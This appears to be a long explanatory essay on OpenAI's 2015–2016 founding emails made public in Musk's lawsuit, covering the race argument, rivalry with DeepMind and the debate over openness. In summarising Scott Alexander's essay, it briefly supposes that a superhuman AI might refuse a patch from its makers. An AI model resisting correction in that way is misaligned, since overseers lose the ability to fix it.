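# OpenAI's founding emails and what critics made of them

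## The founders, the lawsuit and how the emails became public

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 and promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By the autumn of 2024, investors valued the business that had grown out of it at $157 billion, and one of the founders, Elon Musk, was suing the others, alleging that they had betrayed its founding purpose. Both sides cited private emails and text messages as evidence, most of them from 2015 to 2018. The messages show the founders discussing whether anyone could stop the development of AI, how much of their research to publish, who should be in charge and how to fund the work.

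A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Other readers of the emails, especially people who worry about the risks of advanced AI, wanted to know whether the founders took those risks as seriously as they claimed, or whether the talk of safety was a good way to raise money, hire scientists and end up in control.

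### The correspondents

Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX when he became co-chair of OpenAI. His lawyers say he gave the nonprofit more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. He left the board in February 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The other co-chair was Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019.

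Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same title at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever left a research job at Google to be chief scientist. Sutskever sent the two emails that matter most for the argument over motives. The first is a short note of 2 January 2016 about becoming less open as the technology gets closer (the openness email). The second is a long letter of 20 September 2017 about who would control the resulting technology (the control email), which Brockman also signed and which had the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

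Accounts of Shivon Zilis's role differ. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk's later lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, wrote that she had worked at OpenAI since 2016, giving strategic guidance. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes her as Musk's liaison to the lab. The emails fit the second description better, since in them she reports to Musk on what the others are thinking. She later joined OpenAI's board, stepped down around the time Musk was preparing xAI, and joined his lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024. OpenAI also says that Musk asked the lab in early 2017 to lend people to fix Tesla's self-driving software, and that he then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher on the founding team.

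The emails also mention Demis Hassabis often, usually as a threat. He co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI's founders set out to keep him and Google from being the only ones to develop artificial general intelligence.

### AGI, hard takeoff and "open"

The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk's first team of lawyers, in the *Complaint* (2024) that opened the case, defined it as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". The difference mattered financially because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board was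 to decide when the lab had reached AGI. Musk's lawyers alleged that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, was already AGI. They cited Microsoft researchers who had made the weaker claim that it was an early and still incomplete version.

A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to far superhuman AI so fast that there is little time to test or correct the system. People's views on publishing AI research depend largely on whether they expect such a jump. If progress is gradual, many groups with the same published designs can check one another's mistakes and restrain any bad actor. But in a hard takeoff, the first group to finish may determine the outcome for everyone, and published designs help a careless group as much as a careful one.

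The "open" in OpenAI's name can mean that the lab publishes its research and code. The founders also used it to mean that everyone shares in the benefits of AI, which a lab could achieve while keeping its methods secret. The certificate of incorporation, filed three days before the announcement, leaves room for both meanings: the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Musk's lawyers described the founders' agreement as open source, limited only by safety. OpenAI answered that the mission had never required it to give away AGI. These positions are closer than the tone of the lawsuit suggests, because both allow secrecy for safety's sake. The two sides mainly disputed why OpenAI later became secretive. Musk's lawyers alleged "on information and belief", the formula lawyers use when they do not yet have proof, that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design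 to itself mainly for commercial reasons.

### What people suspected before 2024

Critics have been suspicious of OpenAI almost since it began. Six days after it was announced, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?", an essay in which he worried that free access to powerful AI might be the more dangerous option. Other critics doubted that the founders had ever meant to be open, and their doubt grew as the lab published less. Some thought that a second rich lab would start a race with DeepMind and leave everyone less time for safety. Others thought the founders wanted to be in charge, and the events of November 2023 did not ease that suspicion. The board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, but within days he was back and most of the board was on its way out.

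On a more charitable reading, the founders believed that somebody would build AGI whatever they did, so it was better for a careful group to get there first (the race argument), and they chose a nonprofit because that form seemed least likely to leave the result in one company's hands. Public evidence supported this reading. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

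A sincere founder and an insincere one would have published much the same things. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued this about Altman, who they said "feigned altruism" because he knew what Musk feared. Private letters therefore looked like a better test of the founders' sincerity than their public statements.

### Who released what, and why

Musk acted first, suing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. Chan, Beaty and O'Brien (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* that he accused them of betraying the lab's founding aims. His main claim was breach of contract. To show that a contract existed, his lawyers pieced together what they called the "Founding Agreement" from the certificate of incorporation, the launch announcement and a handful of emails, several of which they quoted in the complaint. They attached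 one exchange from June 2015, in which Altman proposes the lab and Musk agrees, as evidence.

OpenAI replied on 5 March with a blog post under the names of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), reproduced emails chosen to show that Musk had known a nonprofit could never raise enough money, that he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control or a merger with Tesla, and that he had accepted in 2016 that the lab would share less of its science. Fortune (2024) took up the first point, reporting that the emails showed Musk had endorsed OpenAI's fundraising.

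If the case continued, more documents were likely to follow through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Fortune (2024) reported a week after the post that OpenAI feared a competitor would use discovery to get at OpenAI's technology, and had asked the court to watch requests for documents closely. Musk dropped the suit in June, one day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court a few months later, according to Tom's Hardware.

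In February, Musk's lawyers had used the emails to try to show what the founders agreed. The *Complaint* they refiled in August alleged that Altman and his partners had "conned" Musk along with the public, so the lawyers now had to show intent. When Toberoff and Parkkinen filed their amended version on 14 November 2024, they therefore attached a much larger set of documents, at least 21 exhibits, most of them emails. *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (Blumberg and Burnson, 2024) gave most attention to the new antitrust claims, which take up a good part of the 107 pages, but people outside the case wanted to read the exhibits. Musk's lawyers offered the exhibits as proof that Altman had courted Musk with promises he did not mean to keep, and that his assurances in 2017 about staying a nonprofit were a lie.

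Musk's own lawyers released some of the most awkward material about him. In the February complaint they quoted his angry message of 20 September 2017, in which he refuses to keep funding the lab unless the others commit to it, and Altman's soothing reply. They left out the control email, which had prompted Musk's message. In November they again omitted it from their own text, summarizing the exchange as "some back and forth", but the exhibit contains the whole thread.

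OpenAI published its second batch on 13 December 2024, two weeks after Musk had asked the court to halt its conversion into a for-profit company. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) arranged the material as a timeline and added material that Musk's side had no reason to show, including technical updates from Sutskever, text messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration of a company that Musk had set up in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new form. Discovery later produced another kind of document, including Brockman's private journal. In *The OpenAI trial and the end of ‘informal’ communications*, Rubinowitz (2026) considered the journal the most important evidence at the trial.

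### The LessWrong compilation

The court exhibits are scanned files in no useful order, and OpenAI's posts scattered the emails among its own commentary. Oliver Habryka put the emails from the exhibits on one page, in chronological order, within days of the November filing. He runs LessWrong, a web forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI since long before OpenAI existed. His page, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, later included the emails from both of OpenAI's posts, marked with a paperclip symbol so that readers can see which side supplied each email. AI-risk critics did much of their rereading in the comments below.

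Habryka had used an AI system to transcribe and assemble the files, and at first he told readers to check the originals before quoting. One commenter angrily asked why he had not checked them himself before posting. Habryka then compared every email with its source. He found that the AI had corrected one of Altman's typos without noting it and had left out one email from a tangled thread. He judged that a person copying by hand would have done worse. He now considers the page safe to quote, except for exactly who was copied in on which message.

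### What the letters leave out

Each side selected emails for a legal purpose, so even accurate copies give an incomplete record. The two sides also framed simple facts differently. Musk's lawyers wrote that he supplied a majority of OpenAI's funding in its first several years. OpenAI wrote that he gave less than $45 million in total, and other donors more than $90 million. Both statements can be true, since they cover different periods, but they leave very different impressions. The body of OpenAI's March post also quotes the openness email but cuts it off with an ellipsis just before Sutskever brings up recruitment.

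The two sides were opponents, so each could expose what the other had cut from the emails, and did. But material that neither side could use may still be missing. The lawsuit was about money, control and promises to a donor, and a long exchange about how to test a dangerous system would have helped neither side much. If the published emails contain little of that kind, that is weak evidence that the founders never wrote any.

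The emails' audience also matters. Nearly everything released in 2024 went to or came from Musk or somebody who worked for him. Musk was very rich, the lab needed his money and name, and his fear of AI was well known. A commenter on Habryka's page suggested that Altman opened the correspondence with the question of stopping AI because he knew it would appeal to Musk. That may be unfair to Altman, who had said similar things in public some months earlier, but nothing in the emails rules it out. Hardly anything the founders wrote that Musk was not going to see appears until the later documents.

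Much of the discussion was never written down. Brockman's first long email to Musk follows up a phone call. Sutskever, writing about exclusive access to a chip design in 2017, thought it "best to discuss on a call". In December 2018 Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware but "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Another commenter concluded from habits like these that powerful people settle things by phone to avoid a paper trail, and that no meeting ever takes place in which anyone reasons carefully about consequences. Someone else thought this was overstated, and pointed out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and had both met him in 2015. The first commenter is probably right about where the important conversations happened, but if so, we can't conclude from the emails that those conversations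 were thoughtless.

OpenAI redacted several passages in its December post, including one directly after Brockman's outline of how the lab's legal form should change over the years. Some of the redacted text has since become public. The openness email was a reply to a warning that Musk had forwarded, and the 2024 texts omit the name of the person who sent the warning. A copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Hassabis. Readers in 2024 were therefore judging the founders' answer without being told that the warning came from the head of the lab the founders were trying to beat. PC Gamer likewise printed the name missing from Musk's email of December 2018, in which he laments that humanity's future is in the hands of "Demis" (Hassabis).

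The two sides' copies of the emails do not always match. In the court exhibit of the control email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints, Sutskever and Brockman had been considering their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement" (a promise not to poach colleagues). OpenAI's version says "(even the non-solicit agreement)". In the exhibit, the agreement is background to their decision, while in OpenAI's version it is part of what they were about to agree to. A LessWrong commenter thought the exhibit was more likely to be accurate, because other emails in OpenAI's posts also looked edited. The time stamps also favor the exhibit. OpenAI's copy shows Altman answering in the same minute as Musk, while the exhibit shows him answering the next morning, which is easier to believe. The complaint about control is the same in both versions, but the exhibit is the better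 source for exact quotation.

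## 2015: the case for building AGI before Google

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and expected to recruit many of the field's best fifty or so people. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", the staff would get pay like that at a start-up if it worked, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

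The email is six sentences long in Habryka's compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and critics have since attacked the reasoning in the first three. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", because the future that seemed safest to him was one in which many people hold the power of AI. Safety "should be a first-class requirement". A team of seven to ten people would start in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman suggested Musk, himself, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

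Parts of this are more careful than the critics allow. The researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so they could get rich, but their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman hoped this would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also thought that whoever ran the team should probably stay off the governing group. (By 2019 he was running OpenAI and sitting on its board.)

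The five-person group looks worse in hindsight. A commenter on Habryka's page jokingly attributed the sentence about the five of them deciding to Lenin, and another reader searched for the quotation and concluded that it might be fake. The joke has a point, because Altman wanted individuals everywhere to end up with power over AI but proposed first giving it to five rich men, and he does not explain how it would pass from them to everyone else.

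He also wanted to hold back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then publish it with a line such as "now that we are doing this", followed by his thoughts on what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. Waiting may have been good tactics, but it also meant that the lab would start before the rules were in place.

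### The second key

Trial exhibits described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) show that in October Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members and three more to join within a year. The board would be the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

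On 20 November Altman put the idea into legal terms. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the nonprofit's board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule.

This is the most concrete safety measure in the 2015 emails, but it covers only release. Someone who expects a hard takeoff worries that a system could be dangerous while it is still inside the lab, before a rule about release would apply. Musk did not comment on the clause, and neither man mentions it again in the emails on Habryka's page from the weeks before the launch.

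In his reply, Musk said he wanted the lab to be separate from Y Combinator and thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.) OpenAI quoted this line near the top of its December 2024 post as evidence that Musk had doubted the nonprofit from the start. The quotation leaves out his explanation that paying people partly in Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", though the full email appears further down the post. In another email that November, which The Verge lists among the exhibits, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", the tax category for American charities. He seems to have been still considering different structures, which was of little use to either side's lawyers.

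### The billion-dollar pledge and the launch

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. He hoped the lab would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In the next sentence he added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. The ideal and the recruiting pitch are hard to separate here, and Brockman seems to have seen no need to separate them.

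Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The actual budget was much smaller. In an email chain that began in February 2016, also among the exhibits, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman was to add $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. That makes $105 million over three years, almost exactly the sum Musk had found too small to announce. OpenAI's own totals, which Fortune reported, suggest that the nonprofit eventually raised something like $135 million from all donors. Musk had promised to cover a shortfall, not to pay on a schedule, so the gap does not prove bad faith, although he did choose the public number for how it would sound.

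He was just as frank about the announcement, telling Altman on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent" and that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this. The two then traded drafts of the opening paragraphs. Neither draft mentions safety or danger, though both men had called AI a threat to human existence that year, Altman in public and Musk in a November email. Perhaps they feared that talk of extinction would put off the researchers they hoped to hire, but the omission still means that the founders were fitting their message to its audience before OpenAI existed.

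A LessWrong commenter thought one small difference between the drafts was important. Musk wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and also to develop toward "the future desired by the sum of humanity". Altman kept only the first aim. The commenter worried that giving every person a loyal AI servant would not produce a good outcome for everyone. The servants could work against one another, and whoever already owned the most factories and robots could soon concentrate power again.

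### The race argument, premise by premise

Altman's May email gives the race argument in very compressed form. Written out in full, it needs at least these premises:

1. Nobody can stop people from developing AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a great deal of say over what happens next.
3. If nobody else tries, Google will probably be first, and that would be bad.
4. A new lab has a real chance of beating Google.
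5. The new lab would handle AGI more safely than Google, or share it more fairly.
6. Starting the lab would not do more harm, by speeding everybody up, than a better winner would do good.

From these it follows that somebody should start the lab.

The founders mostly tried to show that they could beat Google and that they would deserve to. The emails about hiring, salaries and the billion dollars address the first point, while the nonprofit, the second key and the odd pay scheme were reasons to trust the lab more than a company that answers to shareholders.

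Altman asserts without argument that nobody can stop AI. He says he has thought about it a lot, and he may well have given Musk his reasons in person. But he asks only whether anyone can stop AI, not whether anyone can slow it down. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive, but would take ten years longer with only one serious lab. A second well-funded lab may still be a mistake, even though AGI will "happen anyway", because it would shorten that delay. One angry commenter on Habryka's page wrote that Altman had failed "to notice that governments exist" and can pull people out of races that hurt everyone. That is a little unfair, since Altman brings up regulation in both of his first two substantial emails. But he treats it as something for the lab to obey and support, never as a way of making the lab unnecessary.

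The founders also assume that being first matters, which fits poorly with the rest of the plan. Altman wanted to be first and then spread the technology widely, but being first matters most in a hard takeoff, while spreading AI widely is safest if progress is gradual. Someone could hold both views, for instance by expecting the winner to have a short lead and then give it away, but nobody in the 2015 emails says this.

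Nobody in the 2015 emails mentions the harm that a new competitor might do. The nearest thing is a joke Musk made in April 2016, when he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, for an early supercomputer. Musk described OpenAI as a nonprofit that was trying to build safe AGI and, he hoped, was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

### The fear of DeepMind

In May, Altman did not say why Google should not be first. Musk gave a reason in November, when he proposed calling the lab "Freemind". The name would suggest intelligence that anyone could use, as opposed to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Musk also told Altman that if he himself really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief", even if it took time away from SpaceX and Tesla.

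The case was partly personal. Musk had been a close friend of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and had argued with him about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In April 2026 Musk testified that Page had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favors his own species, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk does not mention Page in the 2015 emails on Habryka's page, so the link between their quarrel and OpenAI depends on what Musk and others said later. If Page did believe it wouldn't matter, that was a serious reason not to want him in charge of AGI.

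The rivalry became open on 11 December, the day of the launch. That morning Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference, and he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year immediately. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and forty-five minutes after his own first message Altman reported that he had. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* took the exchange as a sign that DeepMind did not welcome the competition. That is likely, but the only evidence here is Altman's secondhand account, which he gave while asking Musk for money. The staff got $100,000 more the day after the launch, and Brockman asked each of them to promise to ignore all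 counteroffers.

In a September 2025 deposition, reported in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page, fellow Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had all done everything they could to keep Sutskever at the company. He said Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left anyway.

Musk's fear grew after the launch. On 19 February 2016 he estimated that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 percent. Sutskever, who knew the science better, was calmer and replied that the field still lacked key ideas, that several large problems remained besides the one Musk had in mind, and that AI was "doing pretty badly with language right now". Two days later Brockman asked what to do about candidates who had much higher offers elsewhere. Musk told him to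 pay more. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, published during the trial, quoted another email from that year in which Musk complained that "they are playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl", a television programme in which puppies play on a toy football field. By December 2016 he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because people there did not feel enough urgency. Fear of DeepMind had helped to justify a nonprofit in 2015, but a year later it had become an argument against one.

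At the trial, Brockman testified that Musk had been "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis and had asked whether Hassabis was evil, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Brockman was a defendant and had reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support his account. PC Gamer attributes to Altman an undated note, probably from 2016 to 2018, about "race dynamics" with "Demis", which ends "gotta get there first". If the note is his, Altman seems to have shared some of Musk's concern and wasn't only telling him what he wanted to hear.

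Nando de Freitas, who worked at DeepMind for more than a decade and reported directly to Hassabis, wrote in November 2024 that most of the letters' claims about DeepMind are "absolute rubbish", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reported. "We were simply scientists," he wrote, trying to work out intelligence and do good with it. He said they had opened their labs to Musk and others, who "abused our openness". By then de Freitas had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest partner, so he wasn't defending his current employer.

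De Freitas's denial is good evidence about what DeepMind's scientists intended, but weaker evidence about what Google would have done with their work, which was at least half of the founders' worry. He more or less grants this when he later complains that the researchers supplied the ideas and the code and now have no power left except to protest, on apps that billionaires own.

Several LessWrong readers could not see why the founders singled out Hassabis. One pointed out that he had been a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards well-timed betrayal, but that is weak evidence against him. Another thought his values looked like ordinary humanism, so Hassabis having a clear lead should have been close to the best case for anyone who didn't want to be in control himself. A third answered that the founders objected to *anyone* having sole control, however decent, and wanted many people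 to have AGI. The second reader argued that if many people have it, sooner or later one of them will lose control of it or use it to attack the others. They disagree about whether defenders with AGI can reliably stop attackers with AGI. If defenders can't, the founders' case against even a well-meaning DeepMind is much weaker.

### Whether OpenAI made things worse

The harshest comment on Habryka's page quotes the New Testament's warning that temptations are bound to come, "but woe to anyone through whom they come". On this view, you can accept that somebody will build AGI and still refuse to hasten it. The commenter wrote that the founders considered themselves too sophisticated for that, chose to "join the arms race and try to steer it", and left the world worse off than if they had done nothing.

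Another commenter thought the founders' characters explained the choice. In the commenter's view, people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so they probably wouldn't spend much time considering whether to join somebody else's project and improve it. The 2015 emails fit this explanation, since nobody in them proposes working with DeepMind or asks how to make Google's effort safer. In Musk's defence, he had already argued with Page and seen something of DeepMind from the inside, and he may have concluded that an outsider couldn't influence it once Google owned it, though he doesn't make that argument in the emails.

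Musk now agrees with part of the criticism. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI and had ended up speeding up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). His example was Anthropic, a leading AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Musk had reasons to call OpenAI a failure, since he had lost his case against it two months earlier and runs a competitor, but he was also criticizing a project he helped start.

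In the best reply on the forum, a commenter accepts that OpenAI brought AGI closer and asks what would have happened otherwise. The commenter imagines AGI arriving five years later, "with more compute overhang", in the hands of people who don't care about humanity's long-term future "because anyone that did ran away", and doesn't think that world is obviously better. A compute overhang is a stock of powerful hardware that builds up while nobody knows how to use it fully, and it can cause a hard takeoff once someone finds the right method.

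The argument is a serious one, because five extra years would do little good if nobody used them to make AI safer. But it depends on two conditions. The first is that OpenAI would stay under the control of people who cared about the danger, and by 2017 its founders were accusing each other of threatening that. The second is that whoever would have led without OpenAI cared less about the danger. The likely leader in 2015 was DeepMind, and whatever one thinks of Google, the second condition doesn't fit Hassabis well. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, he wrote to Musk warning that its plan to give away its research might make AI more dangerous.

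## January to March 2016: the plan to become less open

Hassabis wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 about interviews in which Musk, Altman and others at OpenAI had been praising open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was "not some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous and might even increase the risk to the world. He linked a blog post that set out some of the more obvious ones, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

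Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman about six minutes later. Forty-eight minutes after that, Sutskever replied that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the lab gets closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. In just under an hour, Musk and Sutskever had accepted an objection to what looked from outside like OpenAI's central principle. Altman and Brockman received both messages, but neither says anything in the published thread.

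The trial exhibit that Internal Tech Emails printed in August 2026 shows Hassabis's name, which was blacked out in the 2024 copies. He was competing with OpenAI for the same scientists, but his advice didn't obviously serve his own interests. Google could use whatever OpenAI published, as Karpathy later pointed out, so a purely selfish rival might have said nothing and used the published research. Nobody in the thread comments on who sent the warning, and it ends with "Yup", without a reply to him.

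### The essay Hassabis linked

The link led to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). It begins with a parable set in the 1920s, in which some people who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb invent a version that anybody can make from the parts of a Model T Ford. A small mistake in building it will blow up half the planet. They send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week the whole planet has been destroyed.

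Alexander took the founders' position from Musk and Altman's interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Levy had asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would be more likely than a single, vastly more powerful one to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong danger. He wrote that if anyone at all had a usable level of control over the first superhuman AI, that would already be better than we have any right to expect.

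He proposed a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. He wins any fair race because he skips the testing, so the only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and give him a big lead. But when everyone publishes, the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI research goes. If Dr. Good works out the basic principles, publishes them, and then stops to test, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch his machine on.

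The argument depends on a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem, and Alexander defends both. He supports the first by comparison with evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter in practice lie in that last short stretch. Computers also aren't limited in size by the birth canal, as human brains are. So once researchers had the few principles needed to build something as clever as a cow, they might get the rest of the way by adding hardware.

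The control problem is the difficulty of making an AI do what its designers meant. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which occasionally tells someone to drive off a cliff. Google can patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not accept a patch. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about the superhuman system it might soon become. Dr. Good therefore needs a lot of time at the cow level, and he loses that time if his plans are already on the internet.

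Alexander grants that OpenAI's approach makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because then the main worry is who owns the AIs. He thinks this worry is small compared to extinction, since competitors eventually overtook Microsoft and governments can break up a monopoly. Even if AI could overpower the American military before anyone reacted, and still obeyed its owner, he says that would be a reason not to give the research to someone malicious.

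Some people who shared his fear of AI were less quick to dismiss the danger of concentrated power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and thought many people were right to fear a few hands holding the power to create AGI and choose its values. Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to turn public opinion against large, secret AI projects, and he brought up how much computing the first human-level AI would require. This matters for the parable because, if building AI takes an enormous data centre as well as the plans, a careless person in a garage isn't much of a threat, and the people to worry about are a small number of rich organisations.

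### What Sutskever conceded

Sutskever summarised the essay as saying that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. The summary is fair, and its mention of hardware makes it more precise than the original. He didn't dispute either condition or say how likely he thought they were, but he told Musk in February that the field still lacked key ideas, so he probably thought the danger was some way off.

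His remedy is to become less open as AI gets closer, which is poorly suited to a hard takeoff. Alexander's point was that a hard takeoff may come with very little warning, and nobody in the thread asks how they would know that they were getting close. If a few principles and a lot of hardware can take a system from cow-level to superhuman intelligence, the lab may have published most of the dangerous knowledge while AGI still seemed far away. Becoming gradually less open works best when progress is gradual and everyone can see roughly how far along they are, but Alexander had no great objection to openness in that case.

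Sutskever then says the "Open" in the name means that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it's "totally OK to not share the science". Many readers in 2024 suspected that he had made this up to suit the moment, which seems too harsh, because Musk was also thinking of intelligence that anyone could use when he suggested the name "Freemind" in November 2015, and his suggestion didn't require publishing code. But the founders had not separated the two meanings in public. Altman told Levy that OpenAI's AI would be "open source and useable by everyone", as if one followed from the other.

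Sharing the benefits of AI but not the science changes the plan quite a lot. The founders had hoped that many people with their own AIs would keep one another in check. If the lab keeps the science to itself, it also decides what counts as a benefit and who gets it. OpenAI would then look much more like DeepMind than its founders had intended. It would still differ in being a nonprofit and in promising to share the benefits, so much would depend on whether it remained a nonprofit and kept that promise.

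In a parenthesis at the end of the email, Sutskever calls sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for now, and perhaps in the medium term, because it helps with recruitment. His February email to Musk helps explain why recruitment mattered so much to him. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people," he wrote, and he considered big computing clusters less important. OpenAI was short of both top people and computing power, and good scientists usually want to publish.

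But the same belief makes early publication more dangerous, because if ideas are what everyone lacks, a published idea is what Dr. Amoral needs. A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, cites Alexander and makes this objection. It argues that by sharing its results, OpenAI was making it easier for other groups to become close competitors of DeepMind, and that some of them might care less about safety than DeepMind did. Those competitors would remain after OpenAI stopped publishing, a problem Sutskever's email does not address.

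### What the founders told the public

Altman had been much less guarded with Levy. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said, with the sole qualification that people who built on OpenAI's work would not have to share what they made. But six months earlier, in the June plan to which Musk replied "Agree on all", he had written that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he had proposed that nobody could release dangerous technology without the board's consent. Perhaps he was thinking only of ordinary research when he talked to Levy. Still, the founders' private emails contradict this statement more clearly than any other they made publicly about openness in these months, and he made it before Hassabis wrote.

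The launch announcement promised less. OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share its patents, "if any", with the world. A lab could keep those promises and still withhold some of its work. The announcement mentions danger only well below the opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman had fussed over, where it says that it would be hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly.

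The founders were more candid in a Reddit question-and-answer session, probably held on 9 January 2016, a week after the email. In the answers that Futurism collected, Sutskever says that the best strategy "today" is to publish papers and release code. If the lab ever made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, he says, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. He defines "Open" almost as he did in his private email, to mean that OpenAI wants everyone to benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. He also raises the control problem himself, giving the example of a robot whose goals are stored in a large neural network, which makes it hard to predict what the robot will want to do.

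Another user asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. Brockman replied that only the mission was immutable and that everything else was a tactic. He said the lab would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled, and would be transparent about any change of approach "unless doing so seems itself unsafe!" A careful reader could tell from this that OpenAI might stop publishing and might not explain why.

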